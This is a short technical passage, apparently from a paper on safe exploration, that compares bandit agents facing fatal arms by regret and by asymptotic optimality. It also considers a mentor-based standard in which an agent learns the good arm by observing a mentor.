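Regret is still useful for comparing agents when none can keep it sublinear. In the version with fatal arms, the safe agent loses 40,000 over a million steps, while the sampler's expected loss is 990,000. The agent that declines the gamble therefore ranks higher by regret, though it ranks lower by asymptotic optimality.

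A standard that compares the agent with a mentor depends on what the mentor knows. If the mentor knows the good arm, an agent like Mentee can identify it by watching the mentor pull it once, and then earn a reward of 1 at every step, even if every other risky arm is fatal.
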